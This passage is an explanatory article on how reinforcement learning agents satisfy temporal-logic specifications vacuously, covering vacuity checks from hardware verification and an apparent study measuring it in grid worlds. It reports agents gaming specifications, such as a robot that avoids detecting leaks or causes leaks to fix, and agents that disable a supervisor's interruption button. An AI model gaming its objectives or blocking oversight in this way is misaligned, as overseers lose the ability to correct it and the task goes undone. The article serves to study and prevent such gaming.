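# Specification patterns that force non-trivial satisfaction in reinforcement learning objectives

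## How can an agent satisfy a specification without doing the task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for picking actions is the policy, and one run of the policy from a starting state to the end is an episode. Training changes the policy to raise the average total reward per episode. Training has no other measure of success, so anything the designer leaves out of the reward has no influence on what the agent learns.

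Choosing rewards by hand is awkward. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that must move boxes without hitting anything. The designer has to decide when to reward the robot, how to weigh a collision against a delivery, and how much reward to give for partial progress. The alternative is to write a specification, which is a formula in temporal logic that defines which sequences of events count as success. Li, Vasile and Belta proposed this in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2017) as a response to reward hacking, where an agent finds a policy that scores well but defeats the designer's purpose.

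An agent can satisfy a formula without doing anything useful, even though the formula removes a lot of guesswork.

### Traces and temporal operators

Specifications refer to labels rather than directly to joint angles or coordinates. Labels are yes-or-no statements, such as "goal" or "leak", that a labelling function attaches to each state. The sequence of labelled states in an episode is its trace. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, points out that a specification is connected to the environment only through labels. An event that changes no label cannot affect whether the specification is satisfied.

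Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Five of these time operators are enough here.

| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| G p | always: p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually: p holds now or at some later step |
| X p | next: there is a next step, and p holds at it |
| p U q | until: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
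| p W q | weak until: the same, except that q may never come if p holds throughout |

Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces. Because episodes end, Bacchiani and many others use a version for finite traces, in which "later" means "before the episode ends" and X p is false at the last step.

To satisfy F or U, an agent needs the required event to happen at some definite step, which Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) call a witness in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*. G and W hold unless something violates them.

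Most of the trouble comes from rules that combine G and F, such as G(request → F grant), which requires a grant to follow every request. The request is the trigger, and the grant is the response that discharges the obligation the request creates. But an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so on a trace with no requests, the rule holds whether or not a request would have been granted. Verification engineers call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning roughly that some part of the formula had no effect on whether the trace passed.

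### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide properties of this kind into safety and liveness properties, and much of the advice on avoiding idle solutions relies on this distinction. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions. A safety property rules out some bad thing. If a run violates it, the bad thing happens at an identifiable moment, and no continuation can repair the damage. A liveness property requires some good thing to happen, and every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that it does. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

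An agent can easily satisfy a specification that contains only safety requirements by doing nothing. The textbook case is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes never be in their critical sections (the code that only one may run at a time) simultaneously. Lamport notes in *Liveness* that an algorithm satisfies this trivially if no process ever enters its critical section. Designers therefore add a liveness requirement. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) give the example "Eventually reach the goal while always avoiding hazards" in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Reaching the goal is the liveness requirement and avoiding hazards is the safety requirement, so a policy that stays safe but never reaches the goal fails the specification.

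A specification can include a liveness property and still be satisfied by an idle agent. "Every request eventually gets a grant" is a liveness property, but Alpern and Schneider observe that it holds on an execution in which neither event happens. They use this point to distinguish liveness from a stricter class, absolute liveness, in which a successful run remains successful when any prefix is added to it. F grant belongs to the stricter class because a grant that occurs in the run still occurs after a prefix is added. G(request → F grant) does not, because a run with no requests or grants satisfies it alone but fails when it follows a request.

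In episodes of fixed length, the agent can put off a response until the last moment but not forever. Every "eventually" in a 20-step episode has an implicit deadline at the end of the episode. Lamport similarly remarks that "this happens within a billion years" is a safety property, since a finite stretch of the run is enough to determine whether it holds.

### From formula to reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues describe the usual method in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The designer translates the formula into an automaton, pairs the automaton with the environment, attaches reward to the automaton's acceptance, and runs an off-the-shelf learning algorithm on the result. The automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time and, for a finite-trace formula, accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

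An automaton for G(leak → F fix), a rule requiring a repair after every leak, needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "repair owed". It starts in "nothing owed", moves to "repair owed" on a step labeled leak but not fix, and moves back on a step labeled fix. The trace passes if the episode ends in "nothing owed". The agent observes the automaton's state along with the environment's, so its policy can depend on whether a repair is outstanding.

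The simplest acceptance reward is 1 at the end of the episode if the trace satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. A policy's average reward then equals its satisfaction probability, the probability that a trace it produces satisfies the specification. Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that for a fixed number of steps, the policy with the highest average reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. They report that for infinite runs, no discounted reward can guarantee this for every specification. Because the reward in the fixed-length case matches the specification, any useless behaviour the agent learns is due to the formula or its labels, and a better learning algorithm will only find that behaviour more reliably.

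*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes combining automata with reward shaping (extra reward for partial progress) as still the standard approach. It names sparse reward as a main difficulty, because an untrained agent learns very little from one yes-or-no verdict on a whole run. This difficulty doesn't apply to vacuous passes. The leak automaton starts in its accepting state, so an agent that does nothing collects full reward from the first episode, while an agent that tries the real task has to learn it first.

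Graded rewards do not obviously help. Li and colleagues replace pass or fail with a robustness degree, a number that measures how far a run is from violating or satisfying the formula. Under their definition, the score of "if p then q" is the larger of the margin by which p is false and the margin by which q is true. An agent can therefore raise its score either by moving further from satisfying p or by satisfying q more strongly.

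### A robot, a leak and a valve

For example, a maintenance robot might work in episodes of 20 steps under the rule G(leak → F fix). Each episode has a 0.3 probability of starting with a hidden leak. The label leak becomes true only when a leak registers, and a hidden leak registers if and only if the robot inspects. The robot carries parts for one repair attempt per episode. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and success makes the label fix true. The robot can also loosen a valve, which always creates a leak that registers immediately.

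Suppose the robot waits for 20 steps. No leak registers, no obligation arises, and the trace satisfies the rule with probability 1.

Suppose instead that the agent inspects and repairs any leak it finds. There is no leak with probability 0.7, and then the rule holds. Otherwise, the rule holds only if the repair succeeds, which has probability 0.9. The satisfaction probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97.

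| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Probability that a hidden leak remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Inspect, then repair any leak | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Loosen the valve, then repair it | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The reward favours waiting over inspecting. A policy that inspects in a fraction x of its episodes scores 1 − 0.03x on average, so training pushes x towards zero. If a leak exists with probability p and a repair succeeds with probability r, inspection scores 1 − p(1 − r) on average, which cannot exceed the 1 that waiting scores. Parts for a second repair attempt would raise the average for inspection to 0.997. Even if every repair succeeded, inspection would only match waiting, and any small penalty for moving would make waiting the better choice again.

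Satisfaction probability alone ranks the robots backwards, because the robot that always satisfies the specification leaves a leak running in three episodes out of ten.

The loophole depends on what makes the label "leak" true. If it were true whenever a leak physically existed, waiting would score 0.7 and inspection 0.97, and the designer would get the intended behaviour. But a sensor that reported every hidden leak would make inspection pointless. When the agent's actions determine what gets detected, the agent has some control over whether the specification requires it to do anything.

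### The unintended routes

Waiting is the simplest form of idling, and it occurs well outside toy examples. Li and Shi (2026) found in *RLVP* that training on penalties for bad actions, with no reward for the outcome, drove task success to zero on every training run. They call this the inaction trap. An agent can also idle while moving. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent stayed safe by oscillating between two or three states near its starting point, and it often failed to reach the goal.

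A busy agent can also avoid the trigger. Bacchiani illustrates this with FrozenLake, a standard grid-world task, where two routes reach the goal in eight moves but only one crosses a square that creates a duty to reset something later. Both routes satisfy the specification with the same return. Sometimes the avoidance is active. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, study software that automatically builds a controller from a formula of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system gives these guarantees". Such a controller can satisfy the formula by forcing the environment to break the assumptions.

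An agent that has already incurred an obligation can postpone meeting it. If the robot registers a leak at step 2, it earns the same reward for repairing it at step 20 as at step 3, however much water escapes in between. The problem is worse on an infinite trace, because no finite delay ever violates F fix ("eventually fix").

The last way is through a property's scope, the stretch of a trace over which it must hold, such as "after Q" or "between Q and R". Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a widely used catalogue of ready-made formulas, gives G(¬Q) ∨ F(Q ∧ F P) for "P becomes true after Q". The first half is true if Q never occurs. A robot given the specification "after the shift opens, inspect the pipes" can therefore satisfy it by never opening the shift, even though the designer may have thought of the inspection as unconditional.

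### The families of remedy

Designers have six broad ways to close these routes:

- A progress obligation requires that something happen eventually or repeatedly, whatever else occurs; F inspect is one.
- Deadlines and counts fix how soon it must happen, or how many times.
- Penalties for idleness or elapsed time leave the formula alone and make waiting cost reward.
- A designer can require the trigger itself to occur, so that a trace without a leak no longer passes.
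- Limits on the agent's control of the trigger hand that event to the environment or to a separate process, which matters for a robot that can loosen its own valve.
- A required witness, an idea from model checking (the automatic checking of a system against a formula), obliges the agent to produce a trace on which the clause made a difference to the verdict.

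## How do verification engineers tell a meaningful pass from a vacuous one?

Hardware engineers ran into the waiting robot's loophole in the 1990s. In model checking, a program checks whether every possible trace of a chip model satisfies a formula. If it finds a trace that doesn't, it returns that trace as a counterexample; otherwise it reports a pass, and the engineer has no trace to examine.

### From antecedent failure to vacuity

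In a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor, Beatty and Bryant called the problem antecedent failure, because the "if" part of a rule (its antecedent) never comes true. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) note that if a chip's environment controls the requests and never sends any, even a broken chip passes a rule about answering them.

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, gave the first formal treatment of vacuity in 1997 and followed it with a journal paper in 2001. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote the IBM group's experience that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% is a rule of thumb from one company, and it describes first runs, before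 anyone has debugged the specification. Most industrial model-checking tools now include vacuity detection, according to *Timed vacuity*, which extends the idea to real-time limits.

Beer and colleagues also extended the idea beyond antecedents. They say a part of a formula does not affect the result if the system would still satisfy the formula no matter what replaced that part. A specification passes vacuously if it contains at least one such part.

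### The strengthening test

Taken literally, that definition calls for infinitely many checks, since there is no end to the formulas one could substitute. Kupferman and Vardi found a general method that needs only one check for each place where a part occurs. It applies to a formula that the system has already passed:

1. Pick a part and count the negations it sits under. An even number gives it positive polarity, and an odd number gives it negative polarity.
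2. Replace a positive part with false, or a negative part with true. The result is the strengthened formula, the version that is hardest to satisfy.
3. Run the model checker on the strengthened formula.
4. If the system passes again, the part played no role and the original pass was vacuous. If the system fails, the counterexample is a witness: a trace that satisfies the original formula but not the strengthened one.

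One replacement is enough because changing a positive part from false to true can never make the formula false. If the formula still holds with that part fixed at false, it holds with anything else there. The same reasoning applies to a negative part fixed at true.

The arrow in G(request → F grant) contains an implicit negation, since "if request then F grant" means "not request, or F grant". So request has negative polarity and grant has positive polarity.

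| Part replaced | Constant | Strengthened formula | Meaning of a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | true | G F grant | Grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks |
| grant | false | G ¬request | No request ever occurs |

A chip that grants each request and issues no other grants fails G ¬request, and the counterexample contains a request. Since the chip passed the original formula, a grant must follow that request, which gives the engineer an example of the chip obeying the rule. The chip also fails G F grant on any trace where requests, and therefore grants, eventually stop. These two failures show that both parts of the original formula mattered, so the pass is meaningful.

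The test can detect a vacuous pass when the maintenance robot waits, but not when it loosens the valve. Suppose the robot's repairs never fail, so that waiting, inspecting and loosening the valve all satisfy G(leak → F fix) on every trace. Replacing fix with false gives G ¬leak. The waiting robot satisfies this too, so its pass is vacuous. The inspecting robot produces a witness in the three out of ten episodes that start with a leak. The robot that loosens the valve produces a witness in every episode, even though the hidden leaks keep running, because the test counts any trigger regardless of its cause.

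The test takes little computation relative to model checking itself. Each part requires one extra run, and Ball and Kupferman report that vacuity detection for linear temporal logic is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Model checking for the same logic is also in PSPACE. The test can require more computation when the same part occurs in several places and the engineer wants to replace all of them together. For CTL, a logic that can also describe what happens on some path or on all paths, deciding whether a part with multiple occurrences matters is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *LASA* (2025), which applies vacuity checking to hardware security properties generated with the help of language models, restates this result.

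A similar test helps to explain failures. In *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?*, Gurfinkel and Chechik classify each result as true or false, and as vacuous or not. A formula is vacuously false in some part if it fails even when the most lenient constant replaces that part. For example, the waiting robot fails the specification F inspect ∧ G(leak → F fix) because it never inspects, and it would still fail if true replaced fix. An engineer can therefore conclude that the repair clause did not cause the failure. Gurfinkel and Chechik recommend running a vacuity check alongside every model-checking run, whether the formula passes or fails.

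### Why the formula cannot demand a witness

Linear temporal logic cannot express the requirement that a system pass only if some trace exercises the clause. A formula in this logic is true or false of a single trace, and a system satisfies the formula when every trace does. Whether some trace contains a request, for example, is a property of the whole collection of traces.

No linear-time formula holds for exactly those systems in which at least one trace contains a request. Suppose such a formula φ existed, and take a system with two possible traces, one with a request and one idle. This system satisfies φ, so both of its traces do. A second system whose only trace is the idle one must then also satisfy φ, but it contains no request, which is a contradiction. In general, deleting traces from a system never makes it fail a linear-time formula it satisfied before, but it can remove the only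 trace with a request.

The nearest formula in linear temporal logic to "some trace contains a request" is F request, which requires a request in every trace. That is often too strong. For example, F leak would fail the robot in an episode where the pipes were sound. CTL can express the weaker requirement directly. Engineers who stay with linear temporal logic check G ¬request separately and want it to fail, because a failure means that some trace contains a request.

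Rewards computed from one episode at a time have the same limitation. They can reward the robot for a leak in this episode, but its trace contains no information about whether a leak occurs in another. A designer who wants to require that the system contain witnesses therefore has to state that requirement outside the formula.

### Disagreements over what counts as vacuous

Kupferman and Vardi's test replaces one occurrence of a subformula at a time. A later definition replaces every occurrence at once with a new label whose value may change from step to step, and requires the formula to hold whatever values the label takes. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues) gives examples where the two approaches disagree.

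The formula (¬busy ∧ ack) ∨ (busy ∧ ack) is a roundabout way of writing ack, so the value of busy is irrelevant. Replacing both occurrences of busy together reveals this, but replacing only one changes the formula's meaning, so the one-at-a-time test misses the redundancy. In grant ∨ (up U grant), the first grant is unnecessary because "up until grant" already holds when a grant comes immediately. The one-at-a-time test detects this, but replacing both occurrences together changes the formula's meaning, which hides the redundancy. Fisman and colleagues conclude that no single definition is better than all the others, and they leave the choice to the user.

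A more practical dispute is whether engineers care about everything the tests flag. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) cites studies reporting that users do not treat every detected vacuity as a problem. Some definitions also need slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for an unimportant warning. These findings seem to conflict with the earlier claim that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem, which appeared in a paper Shoham Ben-David also co-wrote. Part of the explanation may be that later definitions count more passes as vacuous. For example, a chip that hands out grants in a fixed rotation satisfies G F grant, so request plays no role in its pass, but its designer may have wanted a rotation.

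Ben-David and colleagues narrow the check to temporal antecedent failure, which extends the original idea of an "if" part that never comes true to temporal logic. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. They detect it and explain its cause using the automaton already built for the original property, which added negligible total runtime in their experiments. This narrower check is also the relevant one for an agent that collects reward by avoiding triggers.

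### Formulas that are vacuous in every system

The tests so far need a system to run on, but a designer who is still writing the specification has only the formula. Fisman and colleagues call a formula inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to one of its strengthened versions. For instance, G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant) requires grants to keep coming whether or not the system is busy, so it is equivalent to G F grant.

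They also consider a second definition, on which a formula is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, and prove that the two definitions are equivalent. For the main step, suppose each part of the formula matters in some satisfying system. Pooling the traces of all these systems gives one large system that still satisfies the formula and in which every part matters. So if every satisfying system passes vacuously, some single part never matters in any of them.

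Formulas that are redundant or always true turn up in real specifications. Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on a hardware block whose specification had 50 formulas, in which 9 formulas in a set of 17 were redundant. Some cases are beginners' mistakes. Someone trying to say that an error signal, once raised, stays raised forever might write G(error → (error U error)). This formula is true of every trace, because "error until error" holds whenever error does. Other cases arise when several people write separate clauses without noticing how they interact.

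Labels can hide this kind of redundancy. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example with two speed thresholds, 100 and 80. The condition "speed above 100" adds nothing, because any speed above 100 is also above 80. If the engineer gives the two conditions unrelated labels, a vacuity check finds nothing wrong. The check detects the redundancy only after the engineer redefines the labels so that one covers speeds above 100 and the other covers speeds from 80 to 100. A check on the formula alone can miss such relations in reinforcement learning too.

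G(leak → F fix) is not inherently vacuous, since in some systems both parts matter. A designer could therefore run the basic check, find no problem and still train a robot that waits. Fisman and colleagues offer a looser check that would catch this. It tests whether any system could achieve the strengthened formula, here G ¬leak, rather than whether that formula is equivalent to the original. If the environment decided when a leak registers, no controller could guarantee G ¬leak. But here a leak registers only when the robot inspects, so the robot can guarantee G ¬leak by never inspecting, and the looser check would raise a warning before training began.

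The looser version also flags formulas that may be fine. G(request → F(grant1 ∨ grant2)) triggers a warning because a system could satisfy it using only grant1, but the designer may not mind. Fisman and colleagues show that when the environment controls some of the labels, the check takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does deciding whether any controller can satisfy the specification. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* later adapted inherent vacuity to a restricted class of formulas for which controllers can be constructed automatically and efficiently.

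### Vacuity in testing

Designers can't exhaustively model-check most reinforcement learning environments. They work from a batch of recorded episodes, which is closer to software testing. Ball and Kupferman extend vacuity to testing and distinguish two cases. In strong vacuity, part of the specification makes no difference on any run of the system, so either the system or the specification needs to be re-examined. In weak vacuity, part of the specification makes no difference on the tests that were run, which may be a sign of strong vacuity or may only mean that more tests are needed.

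Ball and Kupferman show that checking a finite batch of runs for vacuity takes polynomial time with one-at-a-time replacement. For safety properties, where an automaton monitors each run, they give a simpler method of marking each transition that a run uses and looking for unmarked transitions at the end. This would also work on the two-state leak automaton. If a thousand episodes of the waiting robot never enter "repair owed", the repair clause never applied in any of them.

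In one of their examples, unused transitions in the specification's monitor point to a bug that full coverage of the chip misses. The chip must acknowledge each request immediately or within the next two steps. Three passing test sequences together exercise every transition of the chip, but they leave some of the monitor's transitions unused, including one for an acknowledgement that arrives without a new request. The chip can never produce such an acknowledgement, so a request with no others after it can go unanswered forever.

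Whether a pass is vacuous also depends on the number of traces. Fisman and colleagues observe that on any single trace that satisfies p ∨ q, one half of the formula is dispensable, because if p holds, q could have been false, and vice versa. So a system with only one trace can pass p ∨ q only vacuously, even though the formula contains nothing redundant. Two traces, one with only p and one with only q, are enough to show that both halves matter. An "if … then" statement about a single moment is also an "or" statement, so one successful episode may be too little evidence to tell whether a policy's success is meaningful or vacuous.

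### Cover properties

In day-to-day hardware work, engineers mostly handle vacuity with a simpler device, the "cover" statement. Engelhardt's *Assertion Based Formal Debugging During RTL Development* describes it alongside the other basic statements engineers add to a design. An "assert" states a guarantee, and the tool looks for a trace that breaks it. An "assume" restricts the inputs. A "cover" describes a desired behaviour, and the tool looks for a trace that shows it. Engelhardt notes that, internally, covering a behaviour is the same as asserting its opposite and looking for a counterexample.

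An engineer who pairs the assertion G(request → F grant) with a cover of request is running the half of Kupferman and Vardi's strengthening test that detects antecedent failure. To cover request, the tool tries to refute G ¬request, which is the formula that results from replacing grant with false in the assertion.

*Its the Methodology Stupid*, a guide to hardware verification, requires engineers to pair each assumption with a cover showing that its triggering condition can occur, because an assumption whose condition is unreachable either restricts the proof too much or restricts nothing. Siemens, which sells verification tools, warns that even individually sound properties can pass vacuously if the constraints on the inputs conflict. The verification scripts of the hardware project OpenSecura list the number of proven, vacuous, covered and failing assertions for each block, so a vacuous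 pass isn't hidden in the total of successes.

In *Assert Property vs Cover Property*, a discussion on an engineers' forum, one participant had stopped automatically adding a cover for every assertion because two simulators counted each unexercised property twice, once for the assertion and once for the cover. A report of ten gaps might therefore mean five. This complaint applies to tools that already track whether an assertion was exercised. In another thread, *Conditional Statement in Assertion Property*, a participant says that tools usually either leave vacuous passes out of their records by default or list them separately.

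A cover property needs only one trace. That is enough for a chip, because the model checker has already established that the rule holds on every trace, and the cover only has to show that the rule can apply. A trained policy, however, often acts at random and satisfies its specification only some of the time. If the robot inspected in one episode out of a thousand, it would eventually find a leak and satisfy the cover, but leave almost every leak running.

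## How often do trained agents satisfy a clause without exercising it?

A cover property gives a yes-or-no answer, but evaluating a stochastic policy requires a rate. Bacchiani defines such a rate and measures it for agents trained in nine small simulated worlds.

### Conditional vacuity

Bacchiani applies the strengthening test to individual traces. If a successful trace also satisfies the strengthened formula, the part under test played no role in that episode. Conditional vacuity is the share of successful traces on which this happens:

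V = 1 − P(trace fails the strengthened formula | trace satisfies the original formula)

A policy scores 1 if the clause never matters when the policy succeeds, and 0 if it always matters. Failed traces don't count, because otherwise a policy that usually broke the rule could look as if it exercised the clause. A policy that never succeeds has no score.

Here are the scores for the maintenance robot under G(leak → F fix), with fix as the part under test:

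| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Probability that a leak registers and gets fixed | Conditional vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Inspect, then repair any leak | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Loosen the valve, then repair it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The inspecting robot scores 0.72 even though it does its job, because most of the pipes are sound. The robot that loosens the valve gets a perfect 0. The score therefore means little without a baseline, and Bacchiani provides two.

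The environmental floor is the lowest conditional vacuity any policy can have while satisfying the specification with at least a chosen probability. An agent whose conditional vacuity is well above this floor could have exercised the clause more often.

The floor depends heavily on the chosen probability threshold. In the robot's world, every episode in which a leak registers has at least a 0.1 chance of failure. Only policies that never register a leak satisfy the rule with certainty, so at a threshold of 1 the floor is 1. At 0.97 the floor is 0.72. At 0.90 loosening the valve qualifies, so the floor drops to 0. A designer who insisted on perfect satisfaction would conclude that the environment forces the robot to wait.

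Bacchiani can calculate vacuity floors exactly because the worlds are finite. One method enumerates action plans. Another uses a linear program to search over how often a policy takes each action in each state at each step, subject to the environment's transition probabilities. Each run of the program determines whether any policy can get below a proposed level of vacuity, and Bacchiani repeatedly halves the range of possible levels to locate the floor.

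The other baseline compares each trained policy with similarly successful ones. For each policy, Bacchiani collects the others whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose return on the ordinary task reward differs from its own by at most 5% of the range of returns. The policy's excess vacuity is its score minus the average score of these matched policies.

### Two equally good routes in FrozenLake

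The clearest result comes from FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani trained agents on this specification:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Of the two eight-move paths described earlier, one crosses the square labelled act and then the one labelled reset, and the other avoids act. Replacing reset with false turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids act still passes, so its conditional vacuity is 1, while the path that crosses act now fails and has a conditional vacuity of 0. Because the path that crosses act satisfies the original formula with certainty, the environmental floor is 0, which means the map does not force an agent to leave the reset clause unused.

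The specification already has a progress clause, F goal, which stops the agent from idling but doesn't make it exercise the reset clause, because the agent can reach the goal without triggering that clause. Adding a goal forces the agent to exercise a conditional clause only if every path to the goal passes through the clause's trigger.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents, each with a different random seed, under each of three rewards. The task reward ignores the formula. Sparse acceptance is the pass-or-fail reward described earlier, and distance-based shaping adds a reward at each step for getting closer to a pass. All agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for every action in every state.

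| Training reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval | Implied number of vacuous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task reward alone | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Distance-based shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is calculated from Bacchiani's averages. This version of FrozenLake is deterministic, so an agent with a deterministic policy follows the same path every time and scores either 0 or 1. One agent trained on the task reward never satisfied the formula, which leaves 149 scores. The three averages are consistent with 44, 28 and 24 vacuous agents, 96 in total. For example, 88% of the sparse-reward agents were vacuous, compared with 64% of all agents, so the excess is about 0.24.

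Bacchiani concludes that shaping tends to make the reset clause more relevant than it is for comparable agents. That comparison is correct, but in these counts the shaped agents split almost evenly between the two routes. Although shaping was the best of the three rewards, about half of the agents trained with it still learned a route on which the clause did nothing. The shaped agents' excess is negative mainly because the sparse-reward agents pull up the average.

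Bacchiani doesn't establish why sparse reward favours the vacuous route. Exploration might explain it. Agents make some random moves during training, and an agent that has crossed act can fail in an extra way, by missing reset before the episode ends. The route that avoids act would then earn reward more often early in training, so the agent might settle on it first.

Bacchiani repeated the FrozenLake experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with different learning and exploration rates, and with SARSA, a related algorithm. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one unusual setting, although they all use the same map and formula.

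The vacuous agents may be good at reaching the goal, but nobody has seen what they do after entering act. This matters if a slip or a change to the map ever puts them there. Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the agent that exercises the clause, or to add tests that force the trigger.

### What shaping can and cannot change

The shaping reward in these experiments cannot make the vacuous route any worse than the other one. At each step it pays the change in a potential, Φ, a number that reflects how close the trace is to satisfying the formula. Over an episode of H steps these payments add up to

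(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_H − Φ_{H−1}) = Φ_H − Φ₀

The intermediate terms cancel. The agent can't influence the starting value, Φ₀. The final value, Φ_H, is one fixed number if the trace satisfies the formula and a lower fixed number if it doesn't. The average total reward is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the satisfaction probability, so the optimal policies are the same as under sparse acceptance. In FrozenLake, both routes are optimal under both rewards, and shaping can only affect which optimal policy the agent finds. Bacchiani limits this proof to the potential-based design because other kinds of shaping can change which policies are optimal.

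Shaping made a much larger difference to whether agents learned to satisfy a specification at all. Bacchiani tested this on two grids from earlier research on shielding, a technique that blocks unsafe actions. In one, the agent must visit coloured squares in order while avoiding walls and bombs. Shaped agents learned to satisfy the specification in 28 of 28 runs, each within 3,000 episodes. Agents with sparse acceptance reward or task reward alone succeeded in 0 of 28 runs, even when checked for up to two million and one million episodes respectively. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, shaped agents succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and the others in 0 of 11.

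An untrained agent almost never visits every colour by chance, and an idle agent never does, so neither earns much sparse reward. The failed agents have no conditional vacuity score, so the evidence that shaping reduces vacuity comes only from FrozenLake, not from these grids.

A similar split appeared in Absent Supervisor, a test world where the agent can take a shortcut that is punished only when a supervisor is watching. Shaped agents reached a satisfaction probability of 1 in all 50 runs, while the others stayed at 0.5.

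### Worlds where every agent does the same thing

In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a clause that requires a visit to a maintenance location after a warning. All of the agents, five for each reward, completed the trip without setting off the warning, so they satisfied the maintenance clause vacuously.

Bacchiani calls this invariance and attributes it to the environment. The label is a little too broad for that explanation, because it applies both when the floor shows that the environment forces the outcome and when every agent learned the same thing. For example, the fact that all fifteen taxis avoid a warning doesn't prove that a taxi has to avoid it. In either case, the training reward can't explain a behaviour that all three rewards produced.

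OfficeWorld, where the agent delivers coffee and mail, has two versions. In one, the agent must not touch any decorations, and every agent went around them at no disadvantage. In the other, the agent may collect the coffee and the mail in either order. Agents left each order unused in about half of the results, with no clear difference between rewards. This kind of vacuity is harmless because the designer allowed either order.

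In Water Tank, trained agents did exercise the switching clauses. The controller must keep the water level within bounds, and whenever it switches between open and closed it must stay in the new mode for a few steps. Agents trained on this specification satisfied it with probability close to 1, and the switching clauses had a conditional vacuity of 0. The tank's dynamics make it impossible to keep the water level within bounds without switching, so satisfying the rest of the specification triggers these clauses. F goal did not have this effect in FrozenLake, where agents could reach the goal without triggering the clause.

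In Safe Interruptibility, the agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. Agents trained on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs and had a satisfaction probability of 0. Agents trained on the formula never pressed it and reached 0.5, the highest value possible given the random interruptions. Comparing the vacuity of these two groups would be pointless because they optimised different things.

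Avoiding a trigger can also be the right thing to do. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a drone carrying a heart for transplant that may fly over a playground only if it visits a checkpoint where someone inspects its cargo. The method builds one policy that avoids the playground and another that visits the checkpoint, then keeps whichever performs better. A drone that avoids the playground satisfies the checkpoint rule vacuously, but it also keeps the children safer. It would score just as high on that rule as the waiting robot, so somebody still has to judge whether avoiding the trigger defeats the purpose of the clause.

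### Removing the clause and retraining

A designer might try to find out whether a clause influenced training by removing it, training again and comparing the results. Bacchiani proves that this experiment can mislead. The proof concerns a strong formula and a weak one, where every trace that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one:

1. Suppose some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1.
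2. Every trace it produces then satisfies the weak formula too, so it satisfies the weak formula with probability 1.
3. Under sparse acceptance, no policy can do better than a satisfaction probability of 1. The policy is therefore optimal for both formulas.
4. The shaped reward ranks policies in the same order as satisfaction probability, so the policy is optimal for both formulas under shaping as well.

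In FrozenLake, removing the reset clause leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Both eight-move paths are optimal before and after the change. If the retrained agents took a different path, the designer couldn't tell whether removing the clause caused the difference or the agents had chosen differently between two equally good paths.

The same argument explains why training can leave a vacuous policy in place. A strengthened formula implies the original, so if an agent can satisfy the strengthened formula with certainty, a completely vacuous policy is optimal for the original formula, and neither of the two acceptance-based rewards will push the agent away from it. This applies to both the FrozenLake agent that avoids `act` and the robot that waits. The theorem doesn't apply when no policy can satisfy the strengthened formula with certainty.

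Bacchiani also checked how often published specifications would allow a clean version of the experiment. Of the 173 specifications in the sample, 149 came from DeepLTL, a method for training one agent to follow many temporal-logic instructions, and 24 came from work on reward machines, which describe tasks as automata. Together, the specifications contained 4,526 places where part of a formula could be weakened.

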